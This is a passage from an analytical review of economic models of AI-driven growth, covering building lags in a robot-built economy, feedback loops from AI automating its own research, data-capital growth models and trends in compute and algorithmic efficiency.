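In these figures, new capital works as soon as someone pays for it. When Binder adds a uniform building lag to the round-the-clock case, the time until utilities double rises from 2.4 years to 4.1 years with a six-month lag and to 5.6 years with a one-year lag. A six-month lag thus adds about 20 months, which is what one would expect if three or four rounds of building had to follow one another. New machine-tool plants have to open before they can equip new turbine factories, which have to open before they can equip new power stations.

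Binder thinks a robot economy that builds day and night could realistically take six months for construction and about five weeks for equipment. He puts the resulting average at 0.3 to 0.5 years and the first doubling at about four years. Weighting the two kinds of capital equally would give an average of 0.3 years and a doubling time closer to three and a half years.

The model uses the same lag for power stations as for lathes, although power stations take far longer to build and electricity is also the slowest industry to expand. This probably makes the electricity figures too optimistic. If the roughly linear pattern continued, the first doubling would take almost nine years with an average lag of two years. Today's waits for turbines and grid connections are longer than two years, though they would shorten as capacity grew.

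The model errs in the other direction by starting with no projects under way, so nothing new opens until the first lag has passed. A real economy always has half-finished factories and power stations, and any investment boom before full automation would leave many of them.

### How saving changes the path

If consumption stays at today's level while output grows, the share of output that goes into investment passes 60 per cent by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth. Binder accepts that no real economy would keep consumption down for so long, so he tries two alternatives instead of choosing one theory of how people save.

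The first lets consumption grow at a fixed rate after a one-year wait. The wait is necessary because several industries now sell their entire surplus to consumers and cannot supply more to everyone at once. Even at one of the faster rates Binder tries, utilities double in 3.2 years instead of 2.4. Consumption cannot grow much faster in the model without a longer wait.

The second alternative caps investment at a fixed share of output and still protects present consumption. The table combines this alternative with building lags. Each cell gives the years until utilities double and then until they quadruple, assuming plants run around the clock.

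| Highest share of output invested | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then over 10 |

Saving more than about 70 per cent of output does not speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods cannot absorb the money any faster. Saving 50 per cent instead of 70 delays the first doubling by only a couple of months, since for much of that period a shortage of machinery plants limits growth more than a shortage of saving. The cap on saving matters more for the second doubling. With half of output invested and a six-month lag, the second doubling takes 2.3 years, well above the 20 months that Binder gives for an economy that reinvests half its output and already has the right mix.

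Binder concludes that four to five years is the most plausible range for the first doubling. That range depends on a large rise in saving. US private investment is now about 18 per cent of output, and if it is capped at 20 per cent, the first doubling takes almost six years, before allowing for any lag. High returns would attract more saving, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model, but households and governments would have to change their habits within a year or two.

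### Why dismantling existing capital helps little

The United States has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, many of them homes, shops, offices and hospitals that a fast-growing economy would not build. Binder tests whether the planner could speed up the transition by demolishing or converting some of them. In this version, demolishing an industry's capital returns a fraction of its components to the economy as new supply. For example, a closed car plant might yield a building that another factory can use.

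Even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large fraction of existing capital, utilities double at most a few months sooner. People are still using most of it, and the model doesn't allow their living standards to fall. Much of the rest is in the wrong form, because a house contains timber and concrete but none of the scarce machine tools. Postponing purchases of cars, fridges and other durable goods also makes almost no difference, since they are less than 2 per cent of consumption.

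### If automation comes gradually

The model assumes that AI and robots can do every job from the first day. Binder says a real transition could start more slowly, because investors might take time to redirect their money and early projects might take longer while builders learn to work with robots. But partial automation would have shifted the economy towards machinery and robots before the last jobs became automatable, which would shorten the transition measured from full automation.

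Davidson and Hadshar describe such an earlier stage. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, and robots to replace those workers later. Many workers now produce far less than the best in their trade. Davidson and Hadshar also expect the industrial expansion to start after AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and to be slower at first. Factories could therefore expand for some years using human workers directed by AI, and Binder's timeline would start with more machinery in place.

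A gradual start could also last a long time. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a model in which the tasks still done by people act as weak links and restrain growth. They estimate how much automation contributed to past growth and use the result to speculate about AI. A key assumption is that, on average, people next automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. In such a world, the remaining human tasks may become more and more important over a long period, with no first day of full automation.

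Binder's argument that displaced workers could do the remaining tasks is fairly strong for the transition. If people still did 5 per cent of the work in machine-building, a 16-fold expansion would require a number of people equal to 80 per cent of the industry's current workforce. That number is manageable because the industry is small, but these workers would need training, and the model doesn't include time for it. Binder adds that by the time the economy needs more of these workers than are available, AI will probably be able to do their tasks too, but this assumes the conclusion that Jones and Tonetti dispute.

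Even fully capable AI takes time to spread. Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error, because nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He adds that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, and that people have adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. His comparison with 20 years of uncertainty is fair for estimating when an automated economy will arrive, but three years of slow adoption is a large delay relative to a four-year transition.

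### If markets replace the planner

The planner knows years in advance how many lathes, turbines and power stations the economy will need. Private investors would have to guess, and a toolmaker who expands 16-fold before the orders arrive could go bankrupt. Such mistakes would lengthen the transition.

The profits would still be a powerful incentive. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, underused factories would run longer hours, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. The payback period would lengthen during such a boom, because robots would cost more while they were scarce and the labour they replace would become cheaper as they spread.

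Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all this output. One warned that workers would lose income while the boom drove up energy and material prices, and that high interest rates would prevent households from refinancing their debts. Another replied that automated factories can expand without ordinary customers, as in an arms race. The first reader objected that this is hardly a normal economic boom. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. People could therefore use the output of the first three doublings, if they had the income to buy it. This problem doesn't arise in the model because it assumes a planner who protects everyone's consumption.

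Competition between countries could instead raise saving. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. The same lead gives a smaller production advantage during the transition, since even with no lags utilities do not double in the first two years. But the leader would have far more machinery by then, which matters more for what follows.

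### If trade and production methods can change

Net exports stay fixed in the model, so the United States must produce all its additional machinery and metals itself. Freer trade would help a country that started early, since it could buy machine tools from countries that were not yet expanding. But the world as a whole cannot import, and if several large economies started together, they would compete for the same equipment.

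The model is also based on present trade, so the planner can expand chipmaking at home without first acquiring Taiwan's know-how. A country that lost access to imported advanced chips would first have to learn to make them, and its transition would take longer than the model suggests.

China might make the transition more easily. Binder told a reader that he had found no reliable Chinese data but would expect somewhat faster maximum growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labour relative to capital. The transition also depends on how much heavy industry a country has at the start, which is a separate advantage for China.

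Letting industries change their methods would almost certainly shorten the transition. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, this raises the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year. In the simple seeded-sector formula, doubling g from 0.6 to 1.2 shortens the time to the first doubling from 4.5 to 2.8 years. The real gain would be smaller at first, because old plants would have to produce the first generation of new ones.

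The power supply is an exception because electricity, already the slowest industry to grow, would need more capital per dollar of output if the planner had to replace fossil fuels as well as expand production. In reply to a reader, Binder agreed that the four hours of battery storage in his solar case is too little for a reliable supply and that batteries can be expensive. This cost would slow the first doubling more than it would lower the maximum growth rate, because early in the transition the planner has few plants that can make the equipment.

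### If governments restrict it

The model's lags include no explicit time for permits, so permitting restrictions would lengthen the transition. They would also do more harm during the transition than in steady growth, because firms cannot apply early for permits for a boom they did not foresee. If every project needed two years of approvals at the start, the whole path would be delayed by two years.

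Forethought, the research organisation behind Moorhouse's podcast with Binder, summarises his result as roughly annual doubling even under "heavy regulation". His published calculations offer limited support for this, because they could represent regulation only as a longer lag. With average lags of two years for structures and six months for equipment, the doubling time at maximum growth is already 18 months, even without any other obstacle.

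Binder's main argument is that restrictions would not hold. If one US state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring state, and if China used them and the United States did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two countries would fail unless they could stop every other country from obtaining robots and AI. This is a good argument against a permanent halt, but it does little to establish how long the transition would take. A small permissive country would start with few machinery plants and would depend on imported machine tools and chips, which the large producers could refuse to sell.

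## Models in which AI improves its own chips and software

Binder's calculations mostly hold technology fixed. Other models let AI do the research that improves AI. Better AI then speeds up research, but further improvements become harder to find, and growth accelerates only if the first effect is stronger. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues credit Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) as an early formal model of this process. *GATE*, which appeared two years after Davidson's work, also has equations for hardware and software research.

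### Three feedback loops

In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, which make the next systems more capable. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that discovered algorithmic improvements for language models. This loop runs on chips that are already installed, so it can continue without new construction.

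In the chip-design loop, AI helps design chips that perform more operations per dollar. Existing factories can make many of the new designs, but the chips speed up research only after they are made and installed. A new manufacturing process takes longer because it needs new machines and often a new plant.

In the economic loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, or raises the output of the whole economy, and this pays for more chips. Each round has to wait for data centres and power, and eventually for new chip factories.

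These feedback loops could differ greatly in speed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI capable of doing all AI research might produce far more advanced systems within months, even with fixed compute. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an estimate of perhaps five to 20 years for the other loops.

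### When better software speeds up research enough

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to software, it is

growth rate of S = θ·R^λ·S^(−β)

S is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. As in *GATE*, λ measures the effect of extra effort, while β (φ in *GATE*) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.5 and constant effort, growth halves each time algorithmic efficiency quadruples.

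Now suppose that AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. It can be estimated from past data, because steady progress requires effort to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty:

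λ/β = (growth rate of S)/(growth rate of R)

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Forethought uses the number of human researchers as a proxy and finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which implies a return above 1. But developers have also bought far more compute for experiments. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, counting only researchers gives a return of about 1.6. If experimental compute also grows 3.3-fold a year and accounts for two-thirds of research spending, including it lowers the return to about 1.1, barely enough for acceleration.

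### Research sectors that feed one another

A software loop that is slightly too weak to accelerate by itself could still accelerate if the other loops reinforce it. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises research productivity in others. Higher output also finances more research. Growth is explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

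In the general model, a matrix records how strongly each stock, such as algorithmic efficiency or compute, speeds up the growth of every other stock. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. Roughly, this eigenvalue measures whether an increase in all the stocks leads, through their effects on one another, to a further increase that is larger or smaller than the first.

A simplified version with two research sectors shows how the effects of partial automation combine. Suppose AI does a share f_S of software research, f_H of hardware research and f_Y of the work that produces ordinary output. The number of people stays constant, and human and AI work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1. A 1 per cent increase in effective compute then raises software research effort by f_S per cent, which eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by r_S·f_S per cent, where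 r_S is the return to software research. Hardware efficiency likewise rises by r_H·f_H per cent, where r_H is the return to hardware research. Output and the money available for chips both rise by f_Y per cent.

Effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency, hardware efficiency and the dollar value of the chips, so the three percentages add up. Growth accelerates if

r_S·f_S + r_H·f_H + f_Y > 1

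The parameters of *GATE* imply a return to hardware research of about 1.8. For that value, the table shows the share of hardware research and ordinary production that AI would have to do before growth accelerated, assuming the share is the same in both.

| Share of software research done by AI | Share needed elsewhere if r_S = 0.8 | Share needed elsewhere if r_S = 1.0 | Share needed elsewhere if r_S = 1.2 |
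|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% | Any above zero | None |
| 75% | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| 50% | 21% | 18% | 14% |
| 0% | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Davidson and colleagues run a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in the other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, a point at which the model's quantities become infinite. No real economy can become infinite, so the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

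The simplified condition, which does not use the paper's own parameters, shows why automating 5 per cent can matter so much. With r_S = 1, fully automating software research brings the sum to exactly 1. Automating 5 per cent of hardware research adds 0.09 and automating 5 per cent of production adds 0.05, for a total of 1.14. If AI did only half of software research, with the same 5 per cent of hardware research and production automated, the total would be 0.64 and growth would slow.

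The condition is also consistent with Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research might not. Setting f_Y to 1 reaches the threshold even with no automated research, but automating only software research reaches it only if r_S is at least 1.

An elasticity of 1 is a generous assumption because it means that a few human tasks never hold up the rest of a research project. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This condition is demanding for chip research, where much of the work is running physical experiments in factories.

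### What a chip lag does to an accelerating loop

A building lag doesn't change the threshold for acceleration, as long as the strengths of the links stay constant. If the stock of chips grows at a steady rate, a two-year lag makes it smaller by a constant percentage at every date, but more spending still raises it by the same percentage.

The effect on speed is very large. The table shows continuous annual growth rates for a hypothetical single loop with λ = 1 and β = 0.8. The loop already grows by 50 per cent a year, and each improvement contributes to further research only after a lag.

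| Lag | At the start | After 5 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 250% | Infinite |
| 1 year | 50% | 74% | 99% | 123% |
| 2 years | 50% | 68% | 82% | 94% |

With either lag, growth still accelerates without limit but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Buyers have already ordered the chips that will come into use over the next two years, and a finite number of chips can do only a finite amount of research. In the long run, the growth rate rises by a factor of λ/β, here 1.25, over each lag period. This lack of a singularity depends on chips taking some minimum time to build. If some chips could arrive immediately, the singularity would return at a later date.

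In the model of Davidson and colleagues, the effect of a lag in chip production depends on the strength of the software loop. If the loop is above the threshold by itself, it can accelerate on existing chips, and the lag changes the timing only a little. If it reaches the threshold only with added feedback from hardware and output, a fixed lag removes the singularity and slows the acceleration. The six-year result appears close to this second case if the return to software research is near 1. Six years would then leave time for only three rounds in which new chips produce revenue that pays for more chips.

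A long lag could also change the direction of growth in practice, although it doesn't change the condition. Algorithms may approach a ceiling, or investors may lose patience, before the new chips arrive. Growth would then speed up for a while before slowing down.

### Whether the software loop is strong enough today

Cunningham and eight other economists try to measure the loop as it is now. Two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), explain that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently, which has caused much confusion. The paper therefore studies self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay constant.

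Software progress feeds back into research in two steps. It makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Together with the return to research, this gives the condition

(g_S/g_R) · b · c > 1

Here g_S is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. The number b is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. The number c is how many points the index rises when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

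Cunningham and colleagues set both growth rates at threefold a year, so the return to research is 1. They put c at 6.5, based on how the index rises with training compute, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The condition then holds if b is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made research about 15 per cent more productive.

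They estimate the actual gain by comparing how useful AI was to engineers in early 2025 and in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies from around that time found no clear productivity gain from AI on engineering tasks, but in 2026 Anthropic staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56, a little over half of what acceleration requires. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

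The fourfold figure is probably too high because staff estimated it themselves. It also covers only human work, and research needs compute too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share applies to research effort, a fourfold gain in human work raises total effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

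On the other hand, algorithms may be improving faster than in the calibration, which uses a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency a year. The paper cites one estimate of tenfold a year that covers the whole process of developing a model. The table shows how these two changes affect the result.

| Assumptions | Gain per point needed | Gain per point estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Central calibration | 15% | 9% |
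| Algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| People account for a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Both changes | 7% | 3% |

The finding therefore rests on a rough calculation, and one plausible change to that calculation reverses it. Allowing for the limited share of human work restores the finding, so it is more likely than not to hold for the period the paper covers.

A separate method in the paper supports the same conclusion. It models AI's research contribution as the number of AI researchers multiplied by their capability raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.3. Then b equals this power multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. At a power of 0.3, the loop accelerates only if this share exceeds half. At 0.15, even a share of 100 per cent falls just short of the threshold. But the range of powers is based on estimates from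 2023, which are old for this purpose, of the trade-off between training a model for longer and running it for longer.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If AI doubled research productivity over the last four points, productivity would have risen by about 19 per cent per point, or 17 per cent on the continuous scale the model uses, which is enough for acceleration. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Anthropic's 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

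### What could weaken the software loop

AI seems to run out of easy improvements sooner than people do. In a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found speed-ups cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could keep improving the training at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed.

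Faster progress on one part of the software may also do little for overall efficiency. If two necessary steps each use half of the compute and AI cuts one step's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Further progress then depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which the loop accelerates until it reaches a part that AI cannot improve.

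Compute for experiments could be another bottleneck. Suppose it makes up two-thirds of research effort by cost and its supply is fixed. If its elasticity of substitution with researchers is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise research effort by only 50 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.9, they could raise it 38-fold. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

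A two-year chip lag would slow all three loops if the elasticity is low, because the software loop would also have to wait for new chips. If the elasticity is high, the software loop could keep accelerating on the chips developers already have.

Better algorithms may need more compute to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues find that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones. If this pattern continued while compute stayed fixed, better algorithms would eventually stop improving capability. However, developers may have favoured such algorithms because they expected to have more compute, and they could look for different ones if chips were scarce.

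### How much the economic loop adds

The calibration leaves out the economic loop, partly for simplicity and partly because Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower. Their full condition adds the strengths of three kinds of loop, and growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1. The first is the software loop. In the second, higher output pays for training compute and data, which make AI more capable directly. In the third, higher output pays for the compute that researchers and AI agents need to improve algorithms.

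If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops have to supply the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Training compute alone could supply this if each one-point gain on the capability index increased the money available for training compute by about 7 per cent. Whether a 7 per cent increase is plausible depends on whose money is counted.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Claude's index score has risen by roughly a point a month since early 2025. If better models caused all the revenue growth, each point would raise revenue by about 9 per cent, which would be enough for acceleration. But some of the growth comes from wider adoption of existing abilities, and investors provide much of the companies' money before the revenue arrives.

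The effect on the whole economy is far smaller. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. At a rate of one point a month, that is about 0.02 per cent per point, several hundred times smaller than the estimate for AI companies.

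Both figures could be right for now, because AI companies can grow by taking a larger share of the economy's savings, chips and electricity. Once AI investment is already a large share of output, it can keep growing quickly only if the economy does, which depends on the feedback loop for the whole economy.

Progress in software research might not help the economic loop much either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad capabilities that customers in most industries need. AI could become much better at AI research while remaining mediocre at accounting or construction. The software loop would then accelerate without bringing in the revenue to pay for new factories.

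A one- or two-year chip lag would not change the finding that the software loop is currently too weak, because that calculation holds compute fixed. The lag would delay any help from the economic loop, and other obstacles could delay it further. According to figures the paper cites, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The missing measurements

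AI companies could supply most of the figures needed to narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask mainly for three: how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found almost no data on spending to run AI systems as researchers.

This gap can change the result considerably. If running AI researchers already took a tenth of research spending, and the compute used to run them grew as fast as OpenAI's figure implies, research effort would be growing almost eightfold a year instead of threefold. Unless algorithms were also improving faster, the return to research would be about half as large, and the gain needed per point would rise from 15 to almost 30 per cent.

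The best way to measure how easily research labour replaces experimental compute would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. Since this is expensive, the paper suggests running the experiment with AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

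### Data and capital together

The economic loop can also produce explosive growth without any researchers. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy where production generates the data that train AI. For example, a surgery or a legal case leaves a record from which AI can learn to do the task better. Firms use capital, which includes AI, for a task once it is cheaper than human labour.

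In a fully automated economy where all tasks are alike, the model reduces to

Y = f·D^η·K

Y is output, K is the capital stock, D is the stock of data and f is a constant. The exponent η (eta) is between 0 and 1, so each addition to data raises productivity by less than the one before. The stock of data grows at a rate equal to output, dD/dt = Y, and does not depreciate. Capital grows by the output that people save, minus depreciation.

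If capital is fixed, data alone cannot sustain growth. With η = 0.5, output eventually grows linearly, so its growth rate falls from about 10 per cent after ten years to about 1 per cent after a hundred. If data are fixed, capital accumulation produces growth at a constant rate, as in the simplest models of a fully automated economy.

When capital and data both accumulate, more capital produces more output and therefore more data. More data then make each unit of capital more productive, which leaves more output to invest. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output in this case becomes infinite in finite time, even if data have steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly.

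Any positive η is enough to make growth accelerate because capital accumulation in a fully automated economy is already exactly at the threshold for acceleration. Even a slight limit from land and other natural resources changes this result. If such limits make output depend on K^κ, with κ below 1, growth accelerates only if κ + η is above 1. With a natural-resource share of 5 per cent, η must exceed 0.05, and with a share of 20 per cent, 0.2.

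The date when output becomes infinite is also very uncertain. Without depreciation, and if data and capital start in the right proportions, it is 1/(η·g) years away, where g is the initial growth rate of both data and capital. If g is 5 per cent, that is 40 years with η = 0.5 and 200 years with η = 0.1.

The model assumes that all firms share their data freely and that capital's productivity can rise without limit as data accumulate. In practice, firms keep much of their data private, which would weaken the loop. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that for tasks AI cannot yet do, developers have to pay people to create training data instead of getting it as a by-product of automated work.

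They suggest that the version with fixed capital may describe the short run, when supply chains prevent a rapid increase in compute. In that version, automation can be quick at first, especially in closely related tasks such as software, but people keep doing a slowly shrinking share of the work for a very long time. Strong data loops within software can delay automation elsewhere, because they make it more profitable to use scarce compute for software.

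If capital took two years to build, the economy would at first behave like the fixed-capital version, apart from projects already under way. Growth would still accelerate later, but output would stay finite at every date. In the long run, output's growth rate would double every two years if η were 0.5, and rise by about 11 per cent every two years if η were 0.1.

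## How compute growth affects AI capability

The models of research feedback assume that more compute makes AI more capable. Estimating the size of this effect requires working out how much compute goes into training and what that training achieves. Leading developers use only part of the world's AI compute. Most of their share goes to experiments and serving users, and the small remainder goes to final training runs. Algorithmic efficiency then determines how much each run achieves, and tests measure the resulting system's capability.

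### Where the chips go

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, now SpaceXAI) probably used less than half. Much of the rest served cloud customers and the recommender systems that choose adverts and posts.

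OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into about 100,000, 390,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Compute grew faster than power because newer chips do more operations per watt.

In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. If that ratio held in 2025, final training used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's compute, or about 87,000 H100-equivalents based on its year-end total. That is about half a per cent of the world's working AI compute.

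Changes in the share of compute that goes to research can speed up or slow down research even when total compute grows steadily. OpenAI's total compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, but research's share was lower than in 2024. If that share fell from two-thirds (an illustrative guess) to a half, research compute grew only 3.4-fold. Demand from users may reduce research's share further. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

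Capacity for serving users can grow faster than compute measured in H100-equivalents, because it also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Current growth rates

Most of the figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months.

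| Quantity | Yearly growth factor | Latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 since 2024 | – |
| All installed AI compute | about 3 in 2025 | 12–16 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's compute | about 4 in 2024 and 2025 | 1.7 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
| Largest data centre, compute | 3.3 since August 2024 | 1.5 million H100-equivalents, November 2026 |
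| Largest data centre, power | 2.3 since mid-2024 | almost 1 gigawatt |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 since 2020 | unpublished for closed 2026 models |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 since 2023 | – |

The total compute of chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the installed stock will fall towards the same rate. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. The 2.5-fold rate is also consistent with spending by the large cloud companies. Their capital spending has grown about 70 per cent a year and a dollar buys about 49 per cent more performance each year, which multiply to a factor of about 2.5.

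Training compute has grown much faster than chip sales, partly because developers train for longer and partly because the leading ones use a growing share of the world's chips. That share cannot grow for much longer. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic hold 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches about 80 per cent within five years, or three if the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year. After that, the leaders' compute can grow little faster than chip production.

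The figure of fivefold growth in training compute may already be out of date, because developers have published little about their closed models since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the estimates for later models uncertain.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from how much training compute different models needed to reach the same performance. Their estimates of how fast it improves range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

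Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds training data and model size fixed, which leaves out most of the gains from better data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, covers changes in model design and training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares the test results of models, including Meta's Llama models, with the compute used to train them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, infers efficiency from the length of tasks AI can complete. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute.

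| Estimate | Yearly factor | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | – |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | – |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4–8 | 1–10 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | 60 | – |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the tenfold figure as a best guess and describes the evidence as shoddy. It suggests that better data account for much of the progress. For example, developers trained the small language model DistilBERT to imitate a larger one, and it kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The low estimates in the table leave out gains like these.

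### A worked slowdown

Capability has tended to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase brings a similar gain. Let compute grow by a factor a each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor b. Then

speed of progress = ln(a) + ln(b)

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The speed of progress, measured as the natural logarithm of that factor, is ln(15), or 2.71. If compute instead grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do now, and algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold. The speed is then ln(7.5), or 2.01, which is 26 per cent slower.

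If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute growth, ln(b) also falls by 43 per cent, because ln(2.5) is 43 per cent below ln(5). Algorithmic efficiency then improves 1.9-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold, and overall progress slows by 43 per cent. A system that needs 10,000 times today's effective compute would arrive in 3.4 years at the original pace, in 4.6 years if only compute slows, and in 6.0 years if algorithms slow too.

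Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each increase in effective compute by a factor of e. At that rate, the original pace is about 18 points a year, and the two slower ones are 13 and 10. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the example's starting pace is probably somewhat too fast.

The next table shows how much progress slows when the compute factor falls from 5 to 2.5, for different rates of algorithmic progress. In the middle column, half of algorithmic progress depends on compute growth.

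| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Algorithms independent of compute | Half dependent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 33% | 38% | 43% |
| 3-fold | 26% | 34% | 43% |
| 10-fold | 18% | 30% | 43% |

Rapid algorithmic progress makes up for much of the lost compute if it is independent of compute growth, but its past speed makes no difference if it depends fully on that growth. The two cases differ most if compute stops growing altogether. If algorithms improve threefold a year independently of compute growth, overall progress continues at 41 per cent of its original speed. If they depend fully on it, overall progress eventually slows towards a halt, because improvements keep getting harder to find while experimental compute stays fixed.

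### Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute

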